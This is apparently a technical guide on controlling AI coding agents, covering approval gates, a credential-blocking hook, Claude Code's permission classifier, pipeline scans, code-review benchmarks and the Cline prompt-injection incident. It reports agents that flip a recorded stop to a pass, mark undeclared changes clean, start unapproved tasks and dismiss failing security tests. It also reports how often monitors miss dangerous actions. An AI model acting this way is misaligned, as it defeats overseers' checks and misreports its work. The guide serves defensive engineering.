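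In one other case, the main agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the agent carried on with the next block. The main agent also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, and at least three times it took a new inventory that absorbed such changes. By design, the check also didn't cover files outside the folder, or a second change to a file that an earlier task had already declared.

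The human gates had mixed results. At the archiving stage of one project, the authors reviewed eight proposed notes for the agent's long-term memory one by one and refused five. In another project, they approved every note at once. The worst lapse concerned the figures in a book. The main agent asked whether to replace them, took an unclear answer as a yes and added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. The reviewing agent reported that nobody had approved the new tasks before they started, but it had no power to stop them. The main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, without asking, and the authors had to order the figures restored.

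The study has no comparison group, and Claude Code did much of the analysis of its own logs, so the study can't show what the workflow prevented. The agents that carried out the tasks mostly kept to their files, but they might have done so without the lists. The case for giving the check to a separate program is stronger. A program that compared the files' contents and could halt the session by itself would have ignored changed timestamps, and the agent could not have explained away the result and continued. Abdo and Brom propose this but have not tested it.

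### Scanning in the editor, and a hook that enforces the rule

An editor scanner is a program of that kind, but it usually only warns. A team can check whether the warnings have any effect by counting the problems that reach the pipeline even though the scanner has a rule for them. If that number stays high, the agents or developers are ignoring the scanner, or somebody has switched it off. It is also worth checking packages at this point, because installing a malicious one can do harm long before the pipeline runs. OWASP suggests blocking very new packages from being installed and being suspicious of any less than 30 days old.

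A hook enforces a rule. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a script that protects certain files. The script below adapts it to the steering rule on credentials. It belongs in the project at `.claude/hooks/no-credentials.sh` and must be executable.

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# Block file edits that appear to contain a credential.

TEXT=$(jq -er '.tool_input | .content // .new_string') || {
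  echo "Blocked: the credential check could not read this edit." >&2
  exit 2
}

ASSIGNED="(password|secret|token|api_?key)[\"']?[[:space:]]*[:=][[:space:]]*[\"'][^\"']{8,}"

grep -Eiq -e "AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}" \
          -e "BEGIN [A-Z ]*PRIVATE KEY" \
          -e "$ASSIGNED" <<< "$TEXT"

if [ $? -ne 1 ]; then
  echo "Blocked: possible credential. Use an environment variable." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
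```

An entry in `.claude/settings.json` tells Claude Code to run the script before each edit:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "\"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR\"/.claude/hooks/no-credentials.sh"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

Claude Code passes the proposed edit to the script, which looks for an Amazon access key, the first line of a private key, or a quoted value of eight or more characters assigned to a name like "password." If the script finds one, it ends with exit code 2, and Claude Code cancels the edit and shows the message to the agent, which can rewrite the line. If the script finds nothing, the edit still goes through the normal permission checks because, according to Anthropic's hooks reference, a hook does not approve an edit by producing no output.

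Most programs signal failure with exit code 1, but in Claude Code that code doesn't block anything. Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* calls this the biggest trap in the system. The script therefore also uses code 2 when it can't read the edit. It can't block anything if it is missing, for example because someone renamed the file. A hook that finds nothing looks the same as a hook that never ran, so a team should regularly ask the agent to save a fake key and confirm that Claude Code blocks the edit.

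This hook will sometimes block harmless text, such as a form label that reads `password: "Enter your password"`. It will also miss credentials in other formats, and it only checks changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. Anthropic's guide recommends backing up such hooks with deny rules and a sandbox. The pipeline still needs its own scan for secrets. The settings file needs the same protection as the steering file. Claude Code can run a hook whenever the settings change during a session, to log the change or block it.

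### Approving the agent's single actions

Whether some actions are acceptable depends on the circumstances. Deleting a branch is routine if the agent created it an hour ago, but harmful if the branch holds a colleague's unfinished work. Coding tools used to ask the developer to approve each such command. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, decides instead.

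Claude Code first checks each action against the developer's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule usually permits it and an ask rule prompts a person. Claude Code then permits actions that only read, along with most file edits in the working directory. The classifier reviews the rest. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the steering file and the agent's commands. The agent's explanations are left out because they might sway its decision, and the contents of files and web pages are left out because they might contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier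 had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

Anthropic then compared the classifier with people, in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

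The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Both therefore caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110. As a second check behind the classifier, the testers would have caught six more of the 1,053 commands.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue only partly explains the low refusal rate, because even fresh testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands. Showing someone a single command in the middle of other work seems to be a poor way to get their attention, even early in a session.

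In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object when asked about the work as a whole. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 2.4% in auto mode.

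Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Anthropic gives no session counts for either group and doesn't say what share of all sessions the system flagged. If the system flags harmless auto-mode sessions more readily, the auto-mode percentage would be lower even if the two groups were equally safe. Auto mode was also not yet the default, so the developers who used it may have been doing different work.

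The experiment with the testers is much stronger, but it also has limits. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, since it says that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The classifier also missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people constantly, but wants more independent confirmation and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

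Anthropic also hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test injected instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode. The classifier therefore had almost no successful attacks to block, and the test is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance to injected instructions.

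### What the classifier does not cover

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent evaluation, was much less favorable. It introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts based on four everyday tasks: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts made the type of action clear but often left unclear which objects it should affect, and objects the agent had to leave alone were right beside the permitted ones.

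The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe ones (81.0%). It did not send 51 of these to the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts such edits on the grounds that version control can reveal and reverse them. This is reasonable for source code but less so when the folder also holds files that control a live system, as it did in the benchmark. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe changes it reviewed (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to 32.8%, from 29.7% with no permission checks.

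These figures come from tests of an older version with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Another AI model judged which actions were unsafe and agreed with a human on 44 of 50. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, which now checks edits to certain protected files but still doesn't check other edits in the working directory. A team can reduce the gap by keeping files that control live systems out of that directory, or by putting ask or deny rules on them.

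The two results are consistent because the tests used different kinds of commands. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier identified nearly all of them. In AmPermBench, the commands were ordinary but had the wrong target. To detect that, the classifier would have to determine which of two similar branches belongs to the user, and it often can't because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches.

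Other designs give the reviewer more information. The code editor Cursor has a classifier that can open files to see what a script would do before allowing it to run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't report how often it misses dangerous actions, so we can't tell whether the extra information helps. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval in a system that can roll back a blocked command, which lets the approver consider what the command actually did.

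### Which actions should still stop for a person

Automated checks can handle actions that are easy to undo or that a rule can describe, which covers most of what an agent does in a day. A person should still approve any action that is irreversible, touches production, or creates, uses or extends access to real systems. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

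| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading project files, editing code on a branch, running tests and linters | Machine: allow |
| Installing packages that the project already lists | Machine: allow |
| Adding a new package | Machine, if the package is on an approved list; otherwise a person |
| Contacting a new host from inside the sandbox | Machine: the classifier, within limits the team has set |
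| Writing a credential into a file, or sending code or secrets outside the company | Machine: refuse |
| Deleting data, branches or jobs that the agent did not create | Person, who sees the exact target |
| Deploying to production, changing its database or its infrastructure | Person |
| Granting permissions, or creating or using production credentials | Person |
| Changing steering files, hooks, permission settings or the pipeline | Person |

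This gives the most serious decisions to people, who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Their one advantage over the classifier is that they may know what they meant. For example, a developer can recognize a colleague's branch by its name. People may also pay more attention to rare prompts than to constant ones, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that they think harder about some questions than others. However, none of these studies tested rare prompts, and people caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

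So the prompt shouldn't be the only barrier. In Claude Code, an ask rule sends the action straight to the person, and under the documented order the classifier doesn't review it. This skips a check that works well on obviously dangerous commands, so a team should reserve ask rules for cases where the person has information the classifier can't have. It is safer to give the agent no access to production. The agent can write and explain the database change, and an engineer can read it and then run it from their own account.

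## Setting the machine-checked gates in the pipeline

The pipeline's required checks apply to every pull request, whereas controls in the editor protect only one session, and a developer can switch some of them off. AWS runs four scans in a fixed order, and a failure at any of them stops the pipeline. Tests come later because they need a working build. The last gate is the merge queue, which combines each approved pull request with the latest main code and the changes ahead of it in the queue, then runs the checks again.

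| Gate | What it tests | Sample rule | A defect it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets detection | Whether any text looks like a credential | No cloud access key in any file | A weak default, such as a signing key set to "dev" |
| Static analysis | Whether the source code contains known bad patterns | No `eval()`, which runs text as code | A permission check that isn't there |
| Dependency scanning | Whether the packages have known vulnerabilities | No package with a critical vulnerability | A malicious package that nobody has reported yet |
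| Infrastructure-as-code scanning | Whether configuration files follow policy | Storage must be private and encrypted | A setting that someone later changes by hand |
| Tests | Whether the program behaves correctly on chosen examples | An 11-megabyte upload gets an error | Any case without a test |
| Property-based tests | Whether a general rule holds for many generated inputs | No file over 10 megabytes gets in, whatever its name or type | Breaches of a rule that nobody stated |
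| Merge queue | Whether the combined code passes the same checks | All required checks pass on the combination | Whatever those checks miss |

### Why the gates run in this order

AWS puts secrets detection first because it takes the fewest resources of any scan and the problem it finds is serious. The problem is also urgent, because any key it finds is already in the shared repository by the time the pipeline runs. Deleting the line leaves the key in the project's history, so somebody has to revoke it.

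Static analysis reads the source code without running it. AWS suggests adding rules for patterns that are common in agents' code, such as placeholder credentials, outdated functions and error handling so broad that it hides real faults. Dependency scanning should finish before the tests start, because installing a package can run its code. The infrastructure scan reads the templates that create storage and servers, so it can catch a storage bucket configured as public before it is created.

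Ordinary tests check examples that somebody chose. In a property-based test, somebody states a rule the code should follow, and a library such as Hypothesis generates hundreds of inputs to try to break it. This finds odd cases that few people would think to test, such as an empty file with a very long name.

The merge queue matters more with agents because they open many pull requests at once. Suppose one agent renames the function that looks up a ticket's owner, while another agent's upload endpoint calls it by the old name. The two changes touch different files, so the version-control system reports no conflict, and each passes its tests. The combined code crashes, and without a queue the team would find out after merging.

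If the pipeline stops at the first failure, the agent learns about only one problem per run. The open-source Automated Security Helper runs all four kinds of scan with a single command, on a laptop or in the pipeline. An agent can run it and fix most findings before opening the pull request.

### Turning findings into a pass or a fail

Scanners usually rate each finding by severity, and AWS tells teams to block on critical findings, require a justification for high ones and track medium ones. It also tells them to block on "any critical or high-severity finding," which sounds stricter. The two instructions are consistent if a high-severity finding blocks the merge until one person has written a justification and another has approved it.

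Blocking on every finding would be unworkable. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes scans of 28 applications that AI models had written or rewritten. The scanner returned 8,827 detections, which came down to 513 distinct problems, and Xint confirmed 434 of them. Xint also warns that its severity ratings overstate some risks. For example, it rates most ways of overloading a server as high severity, but many work only if the attacker can first fill the database.

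AWS recommends making gates blocking on the main branch but only advisory on feature branches, where work is unfinished. Otherwise, teams start looking for ways around them. Checks for secrets should still block on every branch, because a key on a feature branch is just as exposed as one on main.

A documented exception should record the finding, the exact package version or line of code it covers, the reason, the approver and an expiry date. The pipeline can then check that a valid exception exists and fail the build once the exception expires. An agent can draft the reason, but a person has to decide whether it is true, because an agent will write a plausible reason for almost anything.

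An agent working on the upload endpoint might use a shell command to put a cloud access key into a test configuration file. The credential hook in the editor doesn't check shell commands, but the secrets scan finds the key and fails the build. Even if the key only opens a test account, an exception isn't worth granting, because replacing the key takes less time than debating an exception.

Next, the dependency scan reports a high-severity vulnerability in the package that reads PDFs. The flaw is in a form-filling function that the endpoint never calls, and no fixed version exists yet. An engineer records this, and a member of the security team approves a 30-day exception. If a customer could trigger the flaw by uploading a crafted PDF, the same rating would be a good reason to refuse the exception.

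A worse flaw gets through the gates. After each upload, the endpoint returns a link ending in the file's number. It checks that whoever opens the link has logged in, but not that the file belongs to them. A customer who changes 1042 to 1043 in the link can read another customer's file, perhaps a photograph of a passport. The code contains no secret or forbidden pattern, and the storage is private because only the server reads from it. The agent's tests all log in as one customer, and so do the property-based tests, however many files they generate. The merge queue repeats these tests and gets the same result.

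Once somebody has stated who may read a file, a machine can check it:

```python
from hypothesis import assume, given, strategies as st

customers = st.sampled_from(TEST_CUSTOMERS)
file_types = st.sampled_from(["pdf", "png", "jpeg"])

@given(owner=customers, other=customers, kind=file_types)
def test_only_the_owner_can_read_a_file(owner, other, kind):
    assume(owner != other)
    link = upload(owner, sample_file(kind))
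    assert download(owner, link).status_code == 200
    assert download(other, link).status_code in (403, 404)
```

The project supplies the list of test customers and the functions that upload and download. The line that expects status 200 (success) is easy to leave out, but without it, an endpoint that never returned a file would pass.

### How often code passes its tests and is still wrong or insecure

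*Done, But Still Working* (November 2026) has the newest figures on how reliably a passing test indicates a correct change. It classified 893 runs of an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, by the first test that the agent ran and passed. In 52% of the runs, the agent had picked the file or module that held the hidden tests used to judge its work, but 28% of its changes in those runs still failed the hidden tests. When it had run only other tests from the repository, or only a script of its own, 40% failed.

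Security is harder to test. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. The researchers removed the vulnerable code, described what the replacement should do without mentioning security, and then attacked the agents' code as it ran. Six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

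Across all six agents, the code was working and secure in 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, 18.3% where it was an access control flaw and 0.7% where it was the exposure of information. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to whether the defense is part of writing code well or a policy that has to be specified. A good agent often checks that data fits into a buffer without being asked, but it can't tell who may read a file if the specification leaves that out.

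Results were much better in a second benchmark from October 2026. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks. About 8% of its working code was insecure, compared with more than two-thirds of Claude Fable 5's in the other benchmark. The tasks probably explain most of the gap, because Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, and their agents often had to rebuild whole files. Neither figure measures what share of a company's own code is vulnerable, but in both benchmarks a good deal of insecure code passed the functional tests.

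Both studies also tested whether asking for secure code helps. For three of the four agents that Wu and colleagues retested, one added sentence raised the share of results that were both working and secure by 15 to 22 percentage points, with almost no loss of function. In the 48-task study, a similar request made the code more secure but also broke more of it, so the combined rate rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. A line about security in the steering file takes little effort to add and is worth trying, but most results in Wu and colleagues' harder benchmark failed even with one.

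Firms that sell scanners report similar patterns. Veracode tested 18 models on four types of flaw and found that 38% of the code was insecure, down from 44%, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. Most of the improvement was in cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a page to run hostile code. Models can often avoid this flaw by following a familiar pattern. They made no such progress on flaws that require following data through several functions.

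In Xint's scans, flaws that let users reach data or actions beyond their permissions made up 11% of the findings in 27 small applications and 28% in one large one. The proposed explanation is that a single ownership check is easy, but a rule that spans hundreds of endpoints leaves gaps. That is sensible, though one large application can't establish a trend. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026), Andrew Wesie of Theori, the company behind Xint, says models also struggle with limits that depend on the whole system, such as the maximum upload size, because the number often isn't in the code.

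DryRun Security had three agents build two applications through 30 pull requests, and its own scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that every codebase contained a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send, but that no agent had connected it to the application. A scan that only checked whether a rate limiter existed would have passed every codebase.

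### How often maintainers would refuse it

Code can also work, contain no vulnerability and still be unfit to merge. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what would make them refuse a change. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so no behavioral test would fail. But if someone later sent the function's output elsewhere, the first line of each long warning would be separated from the rest, and the maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the change.

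At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Stronger models have appeared since. A change that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, so these scores cannot be compared with ordinary test results.

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem.

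That estimate already allows for inconsistency among reviewers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and METR measured the agents against that rate rather than 100%. The comparison still puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the figure of one half may well be too high for current agents. A linter or a steering file could reduce the style complaints in particular.

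### When the agent writes the tests too

An agent usually writes the tests for its own change, and these may prove very little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. More than a third of the fixes changed tests, but only one in nine included a performance test. In most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. The agents studied were mostly older ones, since the pull requests the study compares with human ones date from the first half of 2025.

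A company can catch this by copying a rule from FrontierCode. The pipeline runs the agent's new tests on the code from before the change and requires them to fail. The rule works well for bug fixes but does little for a new feature like the upload endpoint, because any test of an endpoint fails when the endpoint doesn't exist yet. For new features, a team can remove one important line, such as the ownership check, and see whether any test fails. FrontierCode also limits how many lines a change may add, which a pipeline can check just as easily.

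### Invented packages

An attacker can register a package name that models invent. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live Python and JavaScript registries in November. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

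Attackers don't seem to be registering many of the invented names. About 1% of the names had owners within six months, and some of those owners may be researchers or defenders. One of the names carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

These were single answers from models that couldn't look anything up. Churilov didn't test agents, whose rate is probably lower because an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can choose another. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and no error prompts the agent to choose another package.

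A gate should check more than whether a package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine and flagged 179 of 823 package names. About half didn't exist. The rest belonged to real packages with suspicious details. For example, `skimage` resembles the name of the well-known package scikit-image. The flags came from a classifier, and some were probably false alarms. A more reliable gate fails the build if a new package isn't on the approved list. AWS suggests going further and installing packages only from a private registry that the company curates.

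### What the agent must not be able to change

These gates are of little use if the agent can edit them. Wu and colleagues' benchmark handles this well. When the agent stops, the system copies only the files the agent was allowed to edit into a separate container, builds the program there with an unchangeable script and runs tests the agent has never read. Their audit of failed runs shows why an agent shouldn't make the final decision about a test. When Kimi K3's own tests found a security problem, it argued that the test was too strict and left the code as it was.

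A company can't hide all its tests, because agents need most of them to do their work. It can let agents add tests but require a person's approval to change or delete existing ones. The pipeline can also run the main branch's copy of the old tests instead of the copy in the pull request. The company can keep a few tests of critical rules, such as who may read a file, in a separate repository the agent can't access. This stops the agent from writing code that handles only the tested cases. Benchmarks face the same problem, and FrontierCode 1.1 gives a zero to runs flagged for looking up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

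Pipeline files need similar protection. In many setups, a pull request runs the pipeline definition from its own branch, so an agent's edit takes effect before anyone has reviewed it. Teams can keep the required checks in a separate repository, or require approval from a named group for any edit to the pipeline files. They can easily overlook other files that affect the checks, such as scanners' lists of findings to ignore and ordinary project files, which may contain the test command. These files need the same protection, as do the thresholds and documented exceptions.

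Anyone with administrator rights can change branch protection itself, so an agent's account should never have those rights.

### The Cline release

In February 2026, a stranger published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, through its official channel. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) traces the incident to an automation, added the previous December, that used Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report containing injected instructions, and Claude could run shell commands while reading it.

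The automation shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later runs, with the job that published new versions of Cline every night. That job held the release credentials, and the cache gave an attacker a way to reach them. The automation may have looked low-risk because it had no permission to change Cline's code.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on January 1, but Cline didn't act on the report until he made it public on February 9. Cline then removed the automation within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the JavaScript package registry, and the exposed token kept working. On February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which was available for about eight hours (The Hacker News, 2026). The damage was small, as the release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, on users' machines without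 their consent but left Cline's own program unchanged.

The main missing control was separation. AWS advises limiting an agent that reads outsiders' text to read-only access and keeping it apart from any agent that takes trusted actions. Cline's agent could run shell commands and used the same storage as the release job. Scanners and tests would not have stopped the release, because whoever published it never submitted any code to Cline's repository and could skip the pipeline with a working token.

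Cline has since ruled out shell access for any future automation of this kind and stopped using caches in jobs that handle release credentials. It also replaced the permanent npm token with short-lived credentials issued to a particular pipeline run, so there is much less to steal. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one no longer works. On February 9 they had relied on a management page, which listed no active tokens.

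## Choosing a reviewer independent of the agent that wrote the code

A reviewer that understands what the upload endpoint is for could notice that its file link lacks an ownership check, which every scan and test missed. The agent that wrote the endpoint would be a poor reviewer. It left the check out of both the code and the tests, so it will probably miss the omission in review too.

OWASP's draft ban on self-approval would still let a second copy of the same agent approve the code. How different the reviewer should be from the author depends on how many defects both would miss and how much a company will pay to reduce that number.

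### How an AI reviewer works

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a service in which several agents read a new pull request and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against the code's behavior and discards false alarms. For example, if one agent reported that the upload endpoint lacks an ownership check, the verification step would look for such a check elsewhere in the code. The service then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches each one to the relevant line.

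A team can adjust the review in a file called REVIEW.md, which every reviewing agent receives as its highest-priority instructions. One line could require every database query to be limited to the logged-in customer, a rule the scanners lacked. But the file can also be used to exclude whole folders from review, so it needs the same protection as the steering file. Otherwise, a coding agent could exempt its own work from review.

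In the documented preview version, a review never blocks a merge by itself, because it always ends with a neutral result. A team that wants reviews to block merges must add a pipeline step that reads the number of important findings. A review that crashes or times out also ends as neutral and doesn't restart, so the added step should fail if no completed review exists.

The reviewers' findings also have to be combined. GitHub rebuilt its Copilot reviewer in late 2026 so that several AI reviewers examine the same change separately. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) retells the company's example, in which three reviewers read a change to a program that caches product data. All three report that the expiry time is in the wrong unit, two report that a renamed product keeps its old name in the cache, and one warns that the program will crash if a product is missing.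 The first two bugs are real, but the crash is a false alarm because an unchanged file already handles missing products.

Publishing every finding that gets at least one vote lets the false alarm through. Requiring two votes gives the right answer here, while requiring three leaves out a real bug. No threshold suits every change, so GitHub's more expensive tiers add an agent that opens other files and checks each finding.

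Voting also reduces the benefit of using independent reviewers. A different kind of reviewer is useful because it finds bugs that the others miss, and those are the first bugs a vote discards. If two independent reviewers each catch 60% of bugs, together they catch 84% when one report is enough, but only 36% when both must agree.

### What the vendors' figures leave out

Before launching its code review service in March 2026, Anthropic used it on nearly all its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The service found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. A review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average.

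None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer missed. The share of changes that received comments rose from 16% to 54%, but a reviewer could comment on more changes and still miss the worst defect in each one. The 1% probably understates the error rate, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Anthropic's later analysis of the bugs behind claude.ai incidents is more informative. It found that Anthropic's reviewer would have missed about two in three of them.

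Anthropic also reported that, on the team that develops Claude Code, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that developers reversed fell by more than 40% (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). These results are encouraging, but AI review was only one part of the process. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, which summarizes Anthropic's own account, also lists staged releases and switches that turn a new feature off without reversing its code. Those switches could reduce reversals even if the code were no better.

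GitHub estimates how much its reviewers catch. The table combines the set-ups that 송 describes with results from Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

| Tier | Reviewers | How findings are combined | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four copies of GPT-5.6 Luna | Vote | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
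| Balanced | Three copies of GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra checks the findings | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight reviewers on three models | Another agent checks the findings | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

GitHub tested its Lite and Balanced review tiers on 1.4 million pull requests, including outside customers' work, but tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. Some of the difference between the tiers' results may therefore come from differences in the code they reviewed. About a quarter of Balanced's comments did not point to a real issue, the lowest share of the three tiers.

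GitHub's catch rate for AI code review in live use also has a flaw, because a bug that neither the AI nor a person notices doesn't lower it. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains that the company measures this rate by how much human review is still needed afterward. ReviewBench, GitHub's own benchmark, has a similar flaw. Its list of known issues in 219 pull requests comes from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, so it can't include a bug that all of them overlooked.

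### Tests with known bugs

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They used bugs that people had found and fixed, and asked agents to review the change that had introduced each bug without telling them it contained one. Half of the 1,000 open-source tasks used bugs that a human reviewer had caught before the merge, and the other half used bugs found later. The best agent, Copilot's command-line tool with the model Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

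Detection dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one company's private code. More of those bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. The models may also have seen some of the open-source bugs or their fixes in training, but they had certainly not seen the private code. A company should therefore expect a detection rate below 71.9% on its own code. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so the test is not fully independent. However, Microsoft had little to gain from publishing the drop.

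*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates, with the best systems catching about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. It tested older and smaller models, mainly GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and in the simplest set-up the model got a single look at the diff. These differences could account for much of the gap. Judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, yet it caught only 8.1% of the known defects, so a vendor that reports only how useful its comments are has not shown how many defects its tool catches.

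Other benchmarks use human reviewers' comments as the answer key. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models given only the diff raised 15% to 31% of the issues that people had flagged. Tools including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review found about 40% of the issues in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026). Yang and colleagues object to this method because people's comments include trivial complaints and omit real problems. An AI reviewer can lose points for finding a bug that people missed. Tests with confirmed bugs are a better guide to what a company would miss.

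Vendors' own comparisons deserve the least weight. DeepSource's February 2026 survey, *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, reaches the conclusion in its title, though DeepSource also sells code review. *AI code review benchmarks*, from the vendor Qodo, points out that the benchmark by the review company Greptile uses only 50 changes from five repositories, and that unrelated false alarms don't affect the catch rate. Augment expanded that benchmark and ranked its own product first.

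### How much a second check adds

If the best available reviewer misses more than a quarter of known bugs, adding a second reviewer could help, but how much depends on which bugs the second one catches.

Suppose each of two checks misses 40 of 100 defects. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 40% of the 40 defects that escaped the first, and 16 get past both. If the two checks miss the same defects, 40 get past both and the second check adds nothing. Most real pairs fall in between.

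A correlation, r, measures where. Let M₁ be 1 when the first check misses a defect and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second check. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. Their standard deviations are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both checks miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives r. Rearranged, this becomes:

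> P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If each check misses 40% of defects, the joint miss rate is 0.16 + 0.24r, where r is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, 28 defects in 100 get past both checks. The second check catches 12 of the 40 defects that the first missed, whereas an independent check would catch 24.
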